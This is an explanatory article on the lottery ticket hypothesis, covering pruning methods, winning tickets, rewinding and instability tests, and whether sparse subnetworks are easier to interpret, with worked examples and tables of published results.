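# The lottery ticket hypothesis and the interpretability of sparse subnetworks

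## Pruning, sparse subnetworks and what "interpretable" can mean

In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle and Carbin (2018) proposed that a large artificial neural network with random starting values already contains a much smaller network that could learn the same task equally well on its own. The name reflects the idea that the small network drew lucky starting values. Researchers have since also become interested in such networks because having few connections might make them easier for people to understand. That idea needs its own evidence, because a network can train well and still be impossible for people to understand.

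### Weights, units and masks

A neural network uses layers of units to turn an input, such as the pixels of an image, into an output, such as a guess at what the image shows. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives from the previous layer by its weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function to produce its activation. A common choice of function, the ReLU, keeps positive sums and turns negative ones into zero. In image networks, a unit is often a convolutional channel, which applies the same few weights at every position and so produces a map of activations.

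A network's weights start at random values. Training then repeats the same cycle many times, as described in the survey *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (Hoefler, Alistarh and colleagues, 2021). The network processes some examples, a loss function measures how wrong its outputs are, and a backward pass computes the gradient, which shows which way to move each weight to lower the loss. The training algorithm then changes each weight slightly in that direction. The usual version, stochastic gradient descent, uses a few examples at a time. Accuracy on examples kept out of training shows whether the network has learned anything general.

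In a dense network nearly all weights are nonzero. Pruning sets some of them to zero permanently, and magnitude pruning picks the trained weights with the smallest absolute values. Take a layer with three inputs and two units, so six weights, and remove the three smallest:

| | Trained weights | Mask | Trained weights after pruning | Starting weights | Starting weights under the mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
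| Unit 1 | 0.90, −0.05, 0.40 | 1, 0, 1 | 0.90, 0, 0.40 | 0.30, −0.20, 0.10 | 0.30, 0, 0.10 |
| Unit 2 | 0.02, −1.10, 0.10 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, −1.10, 0 | 0.25, −0.40, −0.30 | 0, −0.40, 0 |

The mask has a one for each weight that stays and a zero for each weight that is removed. Half of the weights are now zero, so the sparsity is 50%. For the input (1, 2, 3), pruning changes unit 1's sum from 2.00 to 2.10 and unit 2's from −1.88 to −2.20. The ReLU turns both of unit 2's sums into zero, so the layer's output hardly changes.

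The weights that a mask keeps form a subnetwork. Six weights allow 2⁶ = 64 masks, and *n* weights allow 2ⁿ, so even a small network contains far more subnetworks than anyone could try. The last column of the table shows the kind of subnetwork that the lottery ticket hypothesis is about. Its mask comes from the trained weights, but the weights it keeps are reset to their starting values and trained again.

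Both units in the example survive, each with fewer inputs. Pruning single weights in this way leaves as many units to explain as before, whereas pruning whole units reduces that number by deleting entire rows or columns of the weight matrix.

### Pruning before 2018

Pruning goes back to the late 1980s, as does the hope that it would make networks more readable. According to a survey by Hoefler and colleagues, in 1988 Mozer and Smolensky described better interpretability in sparsified networks. Those networks had tens to hundreds of weights, and the survey leaves open whether anything similar holds for models with millions or billions.

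Most later work aimed instead to save memory, computation and energy. Two early methods, Optimal Brain Damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon, used second derivatives of the loss to estimate which weights the network could do without. Han, Pool and colleagues (2015), in *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks*, chose weights by magnitude, which takes less computation. They trained a network, removed every weight below a threshold and continued training the remaining weights from their trained values, repeating the process for the best results. This reduced AlexNet, a well-known image classifier, from 61 million weights to 6.7 million and the larger VGG-16 from 138 million to 10.3 million, without loss of accuracy. These reductions depended on retraining, without which AlexNet's accuracy began to fall when about a third of its connections were left, rather than about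 a tenth.

In one of these experiments, on a small network for handwritten digits, the surviving first-layer weights were concentrated on the middle of the image, where the digits are. An observer could therefore see from the mask alone where the network gets its information, but not how it distinguishes a 3 from an 8.

### The puzzle and the two claims

By 2018 researchers could remove over 90% of a network's weights after training, but they could not train the resulting architecture well from the start, which could have saved computation. Han and colleagues found that the surviving weights had to keep their trained values, and that gradient descent no longer reached a good solution after they re-initialized some layers. Li and colleagues reported in 2016 that a pruned model trained from scratch did worse than one retrained from the weights it already had. Frankle and Carbin quoted both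 findings and also trained sparse networks whose connections they chose at random. The sparser the network, the slower it learned and the lower its final accuracy.

The lottery ticket hypothesis holds that a randomly initialized dense network contains a subnetwork that matches the full network's accuracy in no more training steps when trained alone from its original starting values. Frankle and Carbin call such a subnetwork a winning ticket. If the hypothesis is right, the earlier attempts failed because they discarded the starting values.

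The lottery ticket conjecture goes further than the hypothesis. It proposes that stochastic gradient descent trains a dense network by finding and training a well-initialized subnetwork, and that dense networks are easier to train because they contain more candidate subnetworks. Frankle and Carbin said this was untested, but that is often overlooked because, as *Understanding the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* points out, many writers call the conjecture the lottery ticket hypothesis. Evidence for the hypothesis does not settle the conjecture, since a dense network could contain a winning ticket even if ordinary training makes no special use of it.

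Both claims are about starting values, training and accuracy. Neither implies that a person could understand what a winning ticket computes.

### Four things people measure

*Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022) defines an interpretability method as any process that characterizes an AI system's computations in terms people can understand. Studies of sparse networks have used at least four quite different measurements that fit this definition.

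Network dissection tests whether a unit matches a human concept by comparing its activation map with images in which people have labelled every pixel as, say, "dog" or "striped". It marks the pixels where the unit's activation is above a level reached at only 0.5% of positions across the dataset. The score is the overlap between the marked and labelled pixels, divided by the total area they cover together (Frankle and Bau, 2019, *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*). If a unit marks 400 pixels, the label "dog" covers 600 and 200 belong to both, the score is 200/800, or 0.25. A unit counts as interpretable if it scores above 0.05, which is a fairly low bar. The method can find only concepts that somebody thought to label.

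A unit can score well on interpretability without being useful. *Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability* (2024) applied another unit-level score, which rewards units whose most activating images resemble each other, and found that pruned networks with an accuracy of 0.1% could still score well. For example, a network that mostly tells colours apart has predictable units but near-random outputs.

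**Attribution maps** mark the input pixels behind a particular decision. A simple version computes how much the score of the chosen class would change if each pixel changed slightly, and highlights the pixels with the largest effect. This calculation is a linear approximation around a single input. Räuker and colleagues warn that when the same technique is applied to internal units, its explanations are only as good as that approximation, and it cannot directly establish causes. These limits also apply when the technique is used on pixels.

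**Small circuits.** A circuit is a small set of nodes and connections said to carry out one behaviour of the model, such as closing a quotation mark with the right character. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) defines a node as a single neuron or channel, and an edge as a single nonzero weight between two nodes. A neuron that reads from one channel and writes to one channel makes a circuit of three nodes and two edges. Gao and colleagues mainly measure interpretability by the average number of edges in a circuit across a set of tasks. They acknowledge that size is only a proxy, and a person may not be able to follow even a circuit of ten edges.

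Of the ways to measure interpretability, people's success at predicting or correcting the model is the closest to what "understanding" ordinarily means. Räuker and colleagues cite an experiment in which people predicted a unit's responses better after seeing natural images that excite it than after seeing synthetic ones, and another in which sparsity, combined with an analysis of neurons, helped a person edit a model. Prediction can also test a circuit. Gao and colleagues worked out that their model estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal over the preceding text. They predicted that a long list would dilute that average and cause mistakes, and it did. Such tests are slow, though. Each of the three circuits they interpreted by hand took a researcher roughly a day.

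A network may do well on one of these measures and badly on another, so a claim about whether sparsity helps interpretability means little unless we know which measure the study used.

### Superposition

Many units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. A leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "red" or "mentions a dog".

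*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can work with three features and two units. Each feature is an arrow in the plane formed by the two units' activations, and the arrows are 120° apart. The first feature adds (1, 0) to the activations, the second adds (−0.5, 0.87) and the third adds (−0.5, −0.87). To read a feature back, one measures how far the pair of activations extends along its arrow and sets negative results to zero, as a ReLU does.

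| Features present | Activations of the two units | Values read back for the three features |
|---|---|---|
| First only | 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Second only | −0.5, 0.87 | 0, 1, 0 |
| First and second | 0.5, 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The scheme recovers a feature perfectly when it occurs alone. It recovers two features that occur together at half strength, and three equal ones cancel out, so it is useful only if features seldom occur together. It also makes the units hard to interpret, since unit 1 responds to all three features and unit 2 to two of them.

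Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that training can produce such arrangements. They gave a small network five features of unequal importance and only two dimensions to store them. When the features were present most of the time, the network stored the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, it stored four in opposing pairs, and at 90% it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon. They wrote that it was very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. Polysemantic units are not proof of superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that if two features are at right angles to each other but rotated by 45° from the units' axes, both units respond to both features, even though the features don't overlap and no information is lost.

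### Ablation

Ablation can show what a network uses a unit for, which observing when the unit is active cannot. Researchers override the unit's activation and check what goes wrong. If a unit detects dogs and the network relies on it, overriding it should lower accuracy on dogs.

Zero ablation sets a unit's activation to zero, while mean ablation fixes it at its average over a large sample of data. Suppose that the activation always lies between 3 and 5, with an average of 4, and that the next layer subtracts 4 from it. Zero ablation then passes on −4, a value that never occurs in normal use and may itself cause any damage. Mean ablation passes on 0, which removes the unit's information but keeps its average level. Gao and colleagues chose mean ablation for this kind of test, but they do not regard it as conclusive. Fixing many nodes at their averages can still put a model in a state it would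 never reach in normal use, and can remove variation on which the model depends.

Researchers also use ablation to apply a mask to nodes. They ablate every node outside a proposed circuit and check whether the behaviour remains. Even if it does, the circuit may reach the right answers in a different way from the full model. Faithfulness is the term for how closely the circuit's way of working matches the full model's.

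### Kinds of sparsity

In this literature, "sparse" can describe a network's weights or its activations. When weights are sparse, most of them are zero and stay zero whatever the input. When activations are sparse, most units output zero for each example, but which units do so can change with the input. Unit 2 in the first table had an activation of zero even before pruning, so a network with dense weights can have sparse activations. The models of Gao and colleagues have both kinds of sparsity, but their weights are much sparser than their activations. About 1 activation in 4 is nonzero, compared with about 1 weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models.

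A mixture-of-experts model, a common design for large language models, contains separate blocks and sends each piece of input through only a few of them. This saves computation, but nearly all the weights inside each block are nonzero, so Gao and colleagues class such models as "weight-dense". Elhage and colleagues use "sparsity" differently, to mean that a feature is rarely present in the data.

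### Less to read, or more packed into each unit

One argument for sparse weights is that they leave fewer connections to explain. A unit that takes input from 1,000 others has 1,000 incoming weights, but at 99% sparsity only ten are nonzero. A weight of zero needs no explanation, and *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) builds on this point in asking what it takes to explain a single weight. A deeper argument comes from superposition. Elhage and colleagues suggest that an ordinary network may be a noisy imitation of a much larger, very sparse one. If so, training a network with sparse weights might bring out the tidy structure that a dense network compresses.

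Superposition also gives a reason to expect pruning to make networks less interpretable. A network with less capacity may have to store the same features in fewer units, which makes each unit harder to interpret. Frankle and Bau tested both expectations, and *When Does Pruning Benefit Vision Representations?* (2025) still starts from the premise that pruning can either improve or reduce interpretability. *Frivolous Units* (2019) made a related comparison between narrow and wide image networks, with as few as a quarter of the usual number of units and as many as four times that number. The units differed, but those in the narrow networks were not consistently more interpretable.

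The two expectations conflict less than they seem to, because one is about connections and the other is about room for features. Räuker and colleagues make a similar distinction: sparse weights simplify the relations between neurons but may not make each neuron easier to interpret. Gao and colleagues both reduce the connections per unit and add room for features, by widening their models while holding the number of nonzero weights constant. Pruning an existing network adds no units, and pruning whole units reduces the room for features.

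## The original experiments on small image networks

Frankle and Carbin stated their hypothesis as a comparison between two training runs. One run trains the dense network f(x; θ), where x is the input and θ is the set of all weights, which start at random values θ₀. The network reaches its lowest validation loss, measured on examples held out for deciding when to stop training, at step j. Its accuracy on a separate test set at that step is a.

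The other run starts from m ⊙ θ₀, meaning that each starting weight is multiplied by its entry, one or zero, in a mask m. The mask stays fixed during training and the training data are the same. This smaller network reaches its own lowest validation loss at step j′, with test accuracy a′. According to the hypothesis, there is at least one mask for which all of the following hold:

- j′ ≤ j: the subnetwork needs no more steps than the dense network.
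- a′ ≥ a: the subnetwork is at least as accurate.
- ‖m‖₀ ≪ |θ|: the number of ones in the mask is far smaller than the number of weights in the dense network.

The conditions do not specify how small "far smaller" is, and they cover the subnetwork's own training steps but not the work of finding its mask. They also do not require special starting values, since a mask that trained well from any random values would meet them too. The idea of lucky starting values therefore needed a separate control experiment. Because the hypothesis is only that a suitable mask exists, one success confirms it for a given network, while a failed search may have missed the right mask.

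### One-shot and iterative pruning

The simplest way to look for a winning ticket is one-shot pruning:

1. Give the dense network random starting values and save a copy of them.
2. Train the network.
3. Remove the chosen share of weights, taking those with the smallest absolute values.
4. Reset the surviving weights to their saved starting values.

Training the result then shows whether it is a winning ticket. Iterative magnitude pruning (IMP) removes a smaller share at a time, typically 20%, and returns to step 2 with what is left. Each round takes 20% of the remaining weights, so a share of 0.8ⁿ survives n rounds. For Lenet, the smallest network that Frankle and Carbin describe in detail, this gives:

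| Rounds | 0.8ⁿ | Share of Lenet's weights left | Weights left, of about 266,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51.2% | 51.3% | 136,500 |
| 7 | 21.0% | 21.1% | 56,100 |
| 9 | 13.4% | 13.5% | 36,000 |
| 15 | 3.5% | 3.6% | 9,500 |

The actual shares are slightly higher than 0.8ⁿ because the small output layer, with 1,000 weights, loses only 10% per round.

Reaching the last row takes 15 training runs, and testing the ticket takes one more, but IMP finds smaller tickets than one-shot pruning does. In an early version of the paper, one-shot tickets fell back to the dense network's performance when 10% to 15% of the weights were left, while iterative tickets matched its accuracy with as few as 3.6% left. Frankle and Carbin also tried carrying the trained weights over from round to round and resetting them only at the end. Resetting them every round preserved accuracy and learning speed at smaller sizes.

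### Lenet on handwritten digits

Lenet-300-100 has two hidden layers, of 300 and 100 units, and ten outputs. Frankle and Carbin trained it to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of 60,000 training and 10,000 test images. They trained every version of the network for 50,000 steps of 60 images each and evaluated it every 100 steps. Afterwards, they identified when the validation loss had been lowest. They averaged the results over five trials.

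Pruning made the network learn faster, up to a point. With 21% of the weights left, it reached its lowest validation loss 38% sooner than the dense network. Further pruning slowed learning again, but accuracy kept rising for a while. With 13.5% of the weights left, accuracy was over 0.3 percentage points higher than the dense network's, or about 30 more correct answers on the 10,000 test images. At 3.6%, the subnetwork performed about as well as the dense network, with some 9,500 weights instead of 266,000.

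By the end of training, all but the most heavily pruned networks classified every training image correctly, so the winning tickets' advantage in accuracy was on new images.

In *A Retrospective for "Lessons Learned from The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis"*, Frankle recalls that reviewers for the NeurIPS conference, which rejected an earlier version of the paper, were deeply concerned that the researchers might have picked settings that happened to work. He calls the concern particularly valid because he had made up most of the networks himself without knowing the standard ones. The published version added about thirty pages of tests. For Lenet alone, these included more than 3,000 training runs with different learning rates, training algorithms, starting distributions and layer sizes. The pattern appeared in nearly all of them, and with plain stochastic gradient descent at the best learning rates,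 subnetworks with less than 1% of the weights still matched the dense network.

Frankle and Carbin found that the tickets had lost individual connections rather than whole units, with every unit keeping incoming connections roughly in proportion to its layer's sparsity. In the smallest matching Lenet, a unit in the first hidden layer would therefore have connections from about 28 of the 784 pixels. Some units kept many more outgoing connections than others, which suggests that some features were much more useful to the network.

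### The same mask with fresh starting values

To test whether the starting values mattered, Frankle and Carbin kept each winning ticket's mask but drew new random values for its weights from the original distribution. They did this three times for each of the five tickets, which gave 15 control runs at every size.

With 21% of the weights left, the reinitialized networks took 2.51 times as many steps as the winning tickets to reach their lowest validation loss, even though they had the same connections and differed only in their initial values. For every 100 steps the dense network needed, the winning tickets needed 62 and the reinitialized networks about 156. The reinitialized networks also began to lose accuracy after much less pruning.

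Pruned networks still learned without their initial weights, and most ended up classifying every training image correctly. *Smarter training of neural networks*, a May 2019 MIT News article, therefore overstates the result when it says they wouldn't learn.

This control is the main evidence for the "lottery" part of the hypothesis, but it shows only that the mask and the initial values work well together. The mask comes from a training run that began at those values, so it may suit them and no others. The control doesn't show whether the values would be good under a different mask, or which property of them matters. Later experiments on signs and masks examined that question.

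### Three convolutional networks

CIFAR-10 is a harder test, with 50,000 small colour photographs for training and 10,000 for testing. Frankle and Carbin used three scaled-down versions of VGG, a family of image classifiers, for this test. The networks, called Conv-2, Conv-4 and Conv-6, have two, four and six convolutional layers, followed by fully connected layers in which every unit takes input from all units in the previous layer.

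The fully connected layers hold 99% of the weights in Conv-2 and 89% in Conv-4, so the researchers pruned them by 20% a round and the convolutional layers by only 10%. For Conv-6, they reported that the fully connected layers held 35% of the 1.7 million weights, and they pruned the convolutional layers by 15% a round. *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (2019), a follow-up that reused the networks, lists 2.3 million weights for Conv-6, which would make the fully connected share about half.

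The effects were larger than in Lenet. At their best sizes, the winning tickets reached their lowest validation loss 2.5 to 3.5 times sooner than the dense networks, and test accuracy rose by more than 3 percentage points in each case. Conv-4's accuracy on validation images rose from 74.9% to 78.6% with 5.4% of its weights left.

Tickets also improved on networks trained with dropout, a technique that switches off randomly chosen units at each step and usually raises accuracy. Dropout raised the dense Conv-4's accuracy to 77.6%, and a winning ticket with 7.6% of the weights reached 82.6%. The speedup was about 1.6 times, smaller than without dropout. In one case, Conv-2 with dropout and a very low learning rate learned nothing in any of three trials until pruning had left it with about a quarter of its weights. Frankle and Carbin noted that removing any random set of weights might have had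 the same effect.

Reinitialization again slowed learning and, with enough pruning, lowered accuracy. But at moderate levels of pruning, the reinitialized Conv-2 and Conv-4 were as accurate as the dense networks or more so, so Frankle and Carbin suggested that the mask alone may help. In an appendix, however, they compared reinitialized tickets with subnetworks whose connections were chosen at random, and found no significant difference in final accuracy for the convolutional networks. The benefit may therefore come from having fewer weights, regardless of which ones remain. In Lenet, the mask did help even with new initial values, probably because only the middle of an MNIST image is informative.

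### Why a smaller network can be more accurate

Frankle and Carbin suggested that the dense network is too complex and may overfit, learning accidental patterns in the training examples, while a very sparse network is too simple. Accuracy would then be highest at an intermediate sparsity.

Both of them later worked on a study that complicates this explanation. In *Pruning's Effect on Generalization Through the Lens of Training and Regularization*, Jin, Carbin and colleagues (2022) trained VGG-16 through all the rounds of a pruning procedure without removing any weights. This dense network was as accurate on new images as any pruned network that kept more than 1% of its weights, so the extra training alone was enough to produce the same gain. Having fewer weights helped mainly when some labels were wrong, because the sparse networks fitted the wrong labels less closely.

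In that procedure, however, the surviving weights keep their trained values and only the learning rate schedule restarts. A winning ticket's weights return to their initial values, so the earlier rounds can help it only through the mask. The result is a reason to be cautious about attributing the higher accuracy of pruned networks in general to their smaller size, but it doesn't explain the gains of the original tickets.

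### VGG-19 and Resnet-18

Later in the paper, Frankle and Carbin test two deeper networks, also trained on CIFAR-10. VGG-19 has 20 million weights, and "Resnet-18" has 271,000. The second network is really ResNet-20, which Frankle says he misnamed by accident. In these networks, they removed the smallest weights across all the convolutional layers together. Layers in VGG-19 range from 1,728 to 2.35 million weights, and Frankle and Carbin suspected that pruning every layer equally turns the small ones into bottlenecks. With the best training settings, they found tickets with as few as 1.5% of the weights by pruning all layers together, compared with 6.9% when they pruned each layer at the same rate.

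Whether they found tickets at all depended on the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights:

| Network | Initial learning rate | Warmup | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 0.1 | None | No winning tickets |
| VGG-19 | 0.01 | None | Within one point of the dense network down to 3.5% of the weights |
| VGG-19 | 0.1 | 10,000 steps | Winning tickets down to 1.5% |
| Resnet-18 | 0.1 | None | No winning tickets |
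| Resnet-18 | 0.01 | None | Winning tickets, with at most 89.5% accuracy |
| Resnet-18 | 0.03 | 20,000 steps | Winning tickets down to 11.8%, with up to 90.5% accuracy |

At the usual learning rate of 0.1 without warmup, the pruned networks did no better with their original initial weights than with new random ones. At 0.01 they again did better with the original weights, but the dense network they had to match was also less accurate, because the hypothesis compares a ticket with a dense network trained in the same way. The dense Resnet-18 reached 90.5% at the higher rate, one percentage point more than the best tickets at the lower rate. VGG-19's subnetworks at 0.01 came close to the dense network's accuracy but did not match it, so Frankle and Carbin did not count them as winning tickets.

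Warmup, which raises the learning rate gradually from zero, closed most of this gap. For Resnet-18 it took up 20,000 of the 30,000 training steps, and the schedule then immediately cut the rate to a tenth of its peak. Even with warmup, Frankle and Carbin found no setting that produced winning tickets for this network at a rate of 0.1, and they could not explain why warmup was necessary. The first steps of training evidently mattered, and researchers later got further with larger networks by resetting weights to their values from an early training step instead of their initial values.

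### Finding tickets in advance

Frankle and Carbin found all of these tickets only after training the full network. Frankle describes the paper's methods as "gratuitously inefficient", and Carbin told MIT News that the remaining task was to identify winning tickets "without seeing the winning numbers first". On Lenet, they tried skipping the initial training and removing the smallest starting weights, but the resulting subnetworks performed worse than winning tickets whose weights had been reset to new random values.

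The amount of training IMP needs has remained a problem. *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (Arora and Teuscher, 2025) compared methods on ResNet-20 with 1.44% of its weights left. The version of IMP that resets to an early step took 3,058 epochs (passes through the training data) and reached 80.9% accuracy. Methods that choose the mask before training took about 160 epochs but reached at most 70.2%. The paper's own method treats the choice of mask as an optimization problem and solves it early in training, once the weights have settled somewhat. It reached 80.3% in 320 epochs.

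*Finding Sparse Subnetworks in One Training Cycle via Progressive Magnitude-Based Pruning* (2026) proposes removing weights gradually during a single training run. On Lenet at 78.9% sparsity, this took 160 epochs, compared with about 436 for seven rounds of iterative magnitude pruning (IMP) and a final training run in the original set-up.

A ticket that needs fewer training steps doesn't necessarily save computing time either. Frankle and Carbin noted that standard software and hardware are not designed to efficiently run networks with individual weights removed. They also tested only small image datasets, because repeated training takes a lot of computation. According to *Lottery Tickets on a Data Diet* (2022), researchers still do not know whether subnetworks that match the dense network exist in general at random initialization, although they have found them after a short period of dense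 training.

### Hints about the conjecture

The lottery ticket conjecture is the further claim that ordinary training works by finding a well-initialized subnetwork. Two results in the appendices are relevant to it but do not settle it.

If dense networks train well because they contain many candidate subnetworks, larger networks should yield better tickets. Frankle and Carbin pruned Lenets of several sizes and found that, at any given number of remaining weights, tickets from larger networks were more accurate. But a larger network also keeps more units after pruning, so its tickets can connect units in ways that a smaller network cannot. The number of weights at which tickets fell back to their own dense network's accuracy hardly depended on the original size, and was between about 9,000 and 15,000 in every case.

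Frankle and Carbin also looked at how the weights changed while the dense LeNet trained. The weights that ended up in the winning ticket changed more than the rest, as one would expect if training concentrated on that subnetwork. However, magnitude pruning could produce the same pattern by itself, because it keeps the weights that are large at the end of training, many of which grew during training.

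## Larger networks: failed replications, rewinding and language models

Frankle and Carbin found winning tickets readily in small networks, but in deeper ones only after they lowered the learning rate or added warmup. Two other groups soon repeated the experiment on larger networks with ordinary training settings. One found that the original starting values had no advantage over new random ones, and the other could not produce winning tickets at all. Frankle and Carbin, with two co-authors, then revised the hypothesis to say that the trainable subnetwork exists a short way into training instead of at the random start.

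### New starting values at the usual learning rate

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning*, doubted that a pruned network needs the weights it inherits from the dense one. They pruned trained image classifiers, gave the remaining networks new random weights and trained them from scratch for the same number of epochs as the dense network. Because a pruned network needs less computation per epoch, they also tried training for more epochs, using up to the same total computation as the dense network.

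When they pruned whole channels, training from scratch with the larger budget nearly always matched or beat fine-tuning, the usual method, which continues training from the inherited weights at a low learning rate. For example, on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and far more photographs than CIFAR-10, a dense ResNet-34 classified 73.31% of the test images correctly. Two pruned versions reached 72.56% and 72.29% after fine-tuning, but 73.03% and 72.91% when trained from scratch with the larger budget.

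When individual weights were pruned, as in Frankle and Carbin's work, networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 mostly matched fine-tuned ones unless the pruning was very heavy. On ImageNet, networks trained from scratch were less accurate than fine-tuned ones. ResNet-50 with 60% of its convolutional weights removed reached 76.09% accuracy after fine-tuning, almost the same as the dense network's 76.15%, but at most 74.91% when trained from scratch.

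Liu and colleagues also compared the original starting values with new ones at two initial learning rates. These are their average accuracies on CIFAR-10 after they had removed 80% of the weights in one go:

| Network | Learning rate | Dense network | Pruned, original values | Pruned, new random values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.1 | 93.76% | 93.74% | 93.72% |
| VGG-16 | 0.01 | 92.69% | 92.75% | 92.07% |
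| ResNet-50 | 0.1 | 93.48% | 91.83% | 91.69% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.01 | 91.06% | 90.92% | 89.71% |

At the usual learning rate of 0.1, the original initial weights changed accuracy by less than the ordinary variation between runs. At 0.01, they raised accuracy by 0.68 percentage points in VGG-16 and 1.21 in ResNet-50. But the lower rate made every network less accurate, and ResNet-50 with new random weights at 0.1 beat ResNet-50 with the original weights at 0.01. Someone who only wanted an accurate sparse network would choose the higher rate and could ignore the original weights.

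Liu and colleagues suggested that a low learning rate may leave the trained weights close to their initial values. If so, a mask chosen from the trained weights would also suit the initial ones. When they pruned whole channels, using the original initial values made no difference at either learning rate.

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, attributed part of the disagreement to how heavily each group pruned. VGG-19 could lose up to 80% of its weights and still match the dense network when the remaining weights started from new random values, and up to 99% when they started from their original values. In ResNet-20, which has about 75 times fewer weights, new random values began to reduce accuracy at much lower levels of pruning. The comparison explains why starting values matter more at extreme sparsity, but because all the runs used warmup,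 it does not overturn Liu and colleagues' result at the ordinary learning rate.

### ImageNet and translation

Gale, Elsen and Hooker (2019), in *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks*, tested the hypothesis on two larger tasks, ImageNet classification with ResNet-50 and English-to-German translation with a Transformer, the design behind most current language models. The dense ResNet-50 reached 76.69% accuracy. The dense Transformer scored 27.29 on BLEU, a measure of how closely a translation resembles a human one.

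They pruned each network gradually during a single training run and kept the final mask. Then they trained the masked network again from its original starting values, from new random values, and from new random values for up to twice as many steps. They did this at sparsities from 50% to 98%. For the Transformer they made five masks at each sparsity and trained each one five times in every variant. For ResNet-50 they used three masks and three runs.

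Gale and colleagues found that none of the retrained networks matched the one that had been pruned during training, and the gap grew with sparsity. Doubling the training time helped the networks with new random values, but did not close the gap. Sparsity alone did not explain the failure, at least in ResNet-50, since gradual pruning with longer training and a more careful distribution of the remaining weights across layers produced an 80% sparse network with 76.52% accuracy, only 0.17 points below the dense one.

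Gale and colleagues thought that the difficulty of the tasks and the size of the models probably explained the failure. They also found their masks by gradual pruning, which lets removed weights return later in the run, while IMP removes weights permanently and resets the remaining ones after each round. In principle, IMP might have found better masks.

Frankle and colleagues tried IMP on ResNet-50 and got the same negative result. Subnetworks whose weights were reset to their initial values lost accuracy after any amount of pruning, and they did no better than subnetworks with new random weights.

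### Resetting to an early step

Warmup had helped, which suggested that a sparse network trains poorly if it takes large, noisy steps at the beginning but can take them later. Frankle and colleagues therefore changed one part of IMP. They saved the dense network's weights after *k* steps, and after each round of pruning they rewound the surviving weights to those values instead of the initial ones. The subnetwork then trained for the rest of the original schedule.

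The result is the same subnetwork that training the dense network for *k* steps and then pruning it would have produced, if the right mask had been known at that point. When *k* = 0, this is the original procedure.

A very small *k* was enough on CIFAR-10. At the usual learning rate and without warmup, rewinding to step 500 in ResNet-20 and step 100 in VGG-19 gave subnetworks that were more accurate than the dense networks. On ImageNet it took a few epochs:

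| Network | Rewinding point | Share of weights removed without loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, pruned once | Epoch 4 of 90 | 70% |
| ResNet-50, pruned in rounds | Epoch 6 of 90 | 80% |
| Inception-v3, pruned once | Epoch 6 of 171 | 70% |
| SqueezeNet, pruned once | Epoch 10 of 150 | 50% |

SqueezeNet is designed to be compact, which may be why fewer of its weights could be pruned. When Frankle and colleagues rewound it to too early a point in training, its subnetworks learned nothing.

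To find out what changes in those early steps, they trained copies of the same subnetwork with the training examples in different orders and measured how far apart the final weights were. In Lenet, copies of a winning ticket ended up 2.8 times closer together than copies of a random subnetwork of the same size. In ResNet-20 at the usual learning rate, where resetting to the start fails, they were no closer than the random copies. Rewinding to a later step brought them closer together, and accuracy rose at the same time.

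Distance between weights is hard to interpret, though, because two networks with quite different weights can behave alike, and a small change to certain weights can ruin a network's performance. The same researchers soon replaced the measure with one based on errors.

### The instability test

In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019), the test again begins with two copies of one network. Both copies have the same weights, but they train on the examples in different random orders and with different random alterations to the images. Call their final weights W₁ and W₂. The researchers then construct a series of networks between them by mixing the weights:

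W(α) = αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂, with α running from 0 to 1.

At α = 0.5, every weight is the average of its values in the two trained copies. The researchers measure the error of 30 mixtures at different values of α, without training them further. The network's instability is the highest error along the line minus the average error of the two trained copies. If the copies have errors of 8% and 9% and the worst mixture has an error of 60%, the instability is 60 − 8.5 = 51.5 percentage points.

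Averaging the weights of two good networks can produce a bad one. For example, a network with two weights, *a* and *b*, might output *a* × *b* × *x* when the correct answer is *x*. The weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both give the correct answer for every input, but their average, (0, 0), gives zero for every input. The straight line between the two solutions therefore passes through a region of high error.

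If the error stays flat along the line, the two copies have reached the same low-error region despite training on the examples in different orders. Frankle and colleagues call the pair linearly mode connected and the original network stable. They count an instability below 2 percentage points as zero, to allow for noise.

Among the dense networks the researchers tested, only Lenet was stable from its random start. In the others, the error of the mixtures rose to the level of random guessing (90% on CIFAR-10). When the researchers trained each network for *k* steps before copying it, every network became stable well before the end of training. Later copies had less time to drift apart, but that does not fully explain the result, because ResNet-20 and VGG-16 gave the same results when the copies were trained for the full length after the split.

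### Stable subnetworks and accurate subnetworks

The same test distinguishes the cases in which IMP works from those in which it fails. For each network, Frankle and colleagues took the sparsest subnetwork that could match the dense network's accuracy from any rewinding point. They measured its accuracy after a reset to the initial values, and then looked for the point at which it became stable:

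| Network | Accuracy lost after a reset to initial values | Subnetwork stable from | Dense network stable from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenet | 0.1 points | Initialization | Initialization |
| ResNet-20 | 3.2 points | Step 500 (0.8% of training) | Step 2,000 (3%) |
| VGG-16 | 2.8 points | Step 1,000 (1.6%) | Step 1,000 (1.6%) |
| ResNet-50 | 2.4 points | Epoch 5 (5.5%) | Epoch 18 (20%) |
| Inception-v3 | 2.4 points | Epoch 6 (3.5%) | Epoch 28 (16%) |

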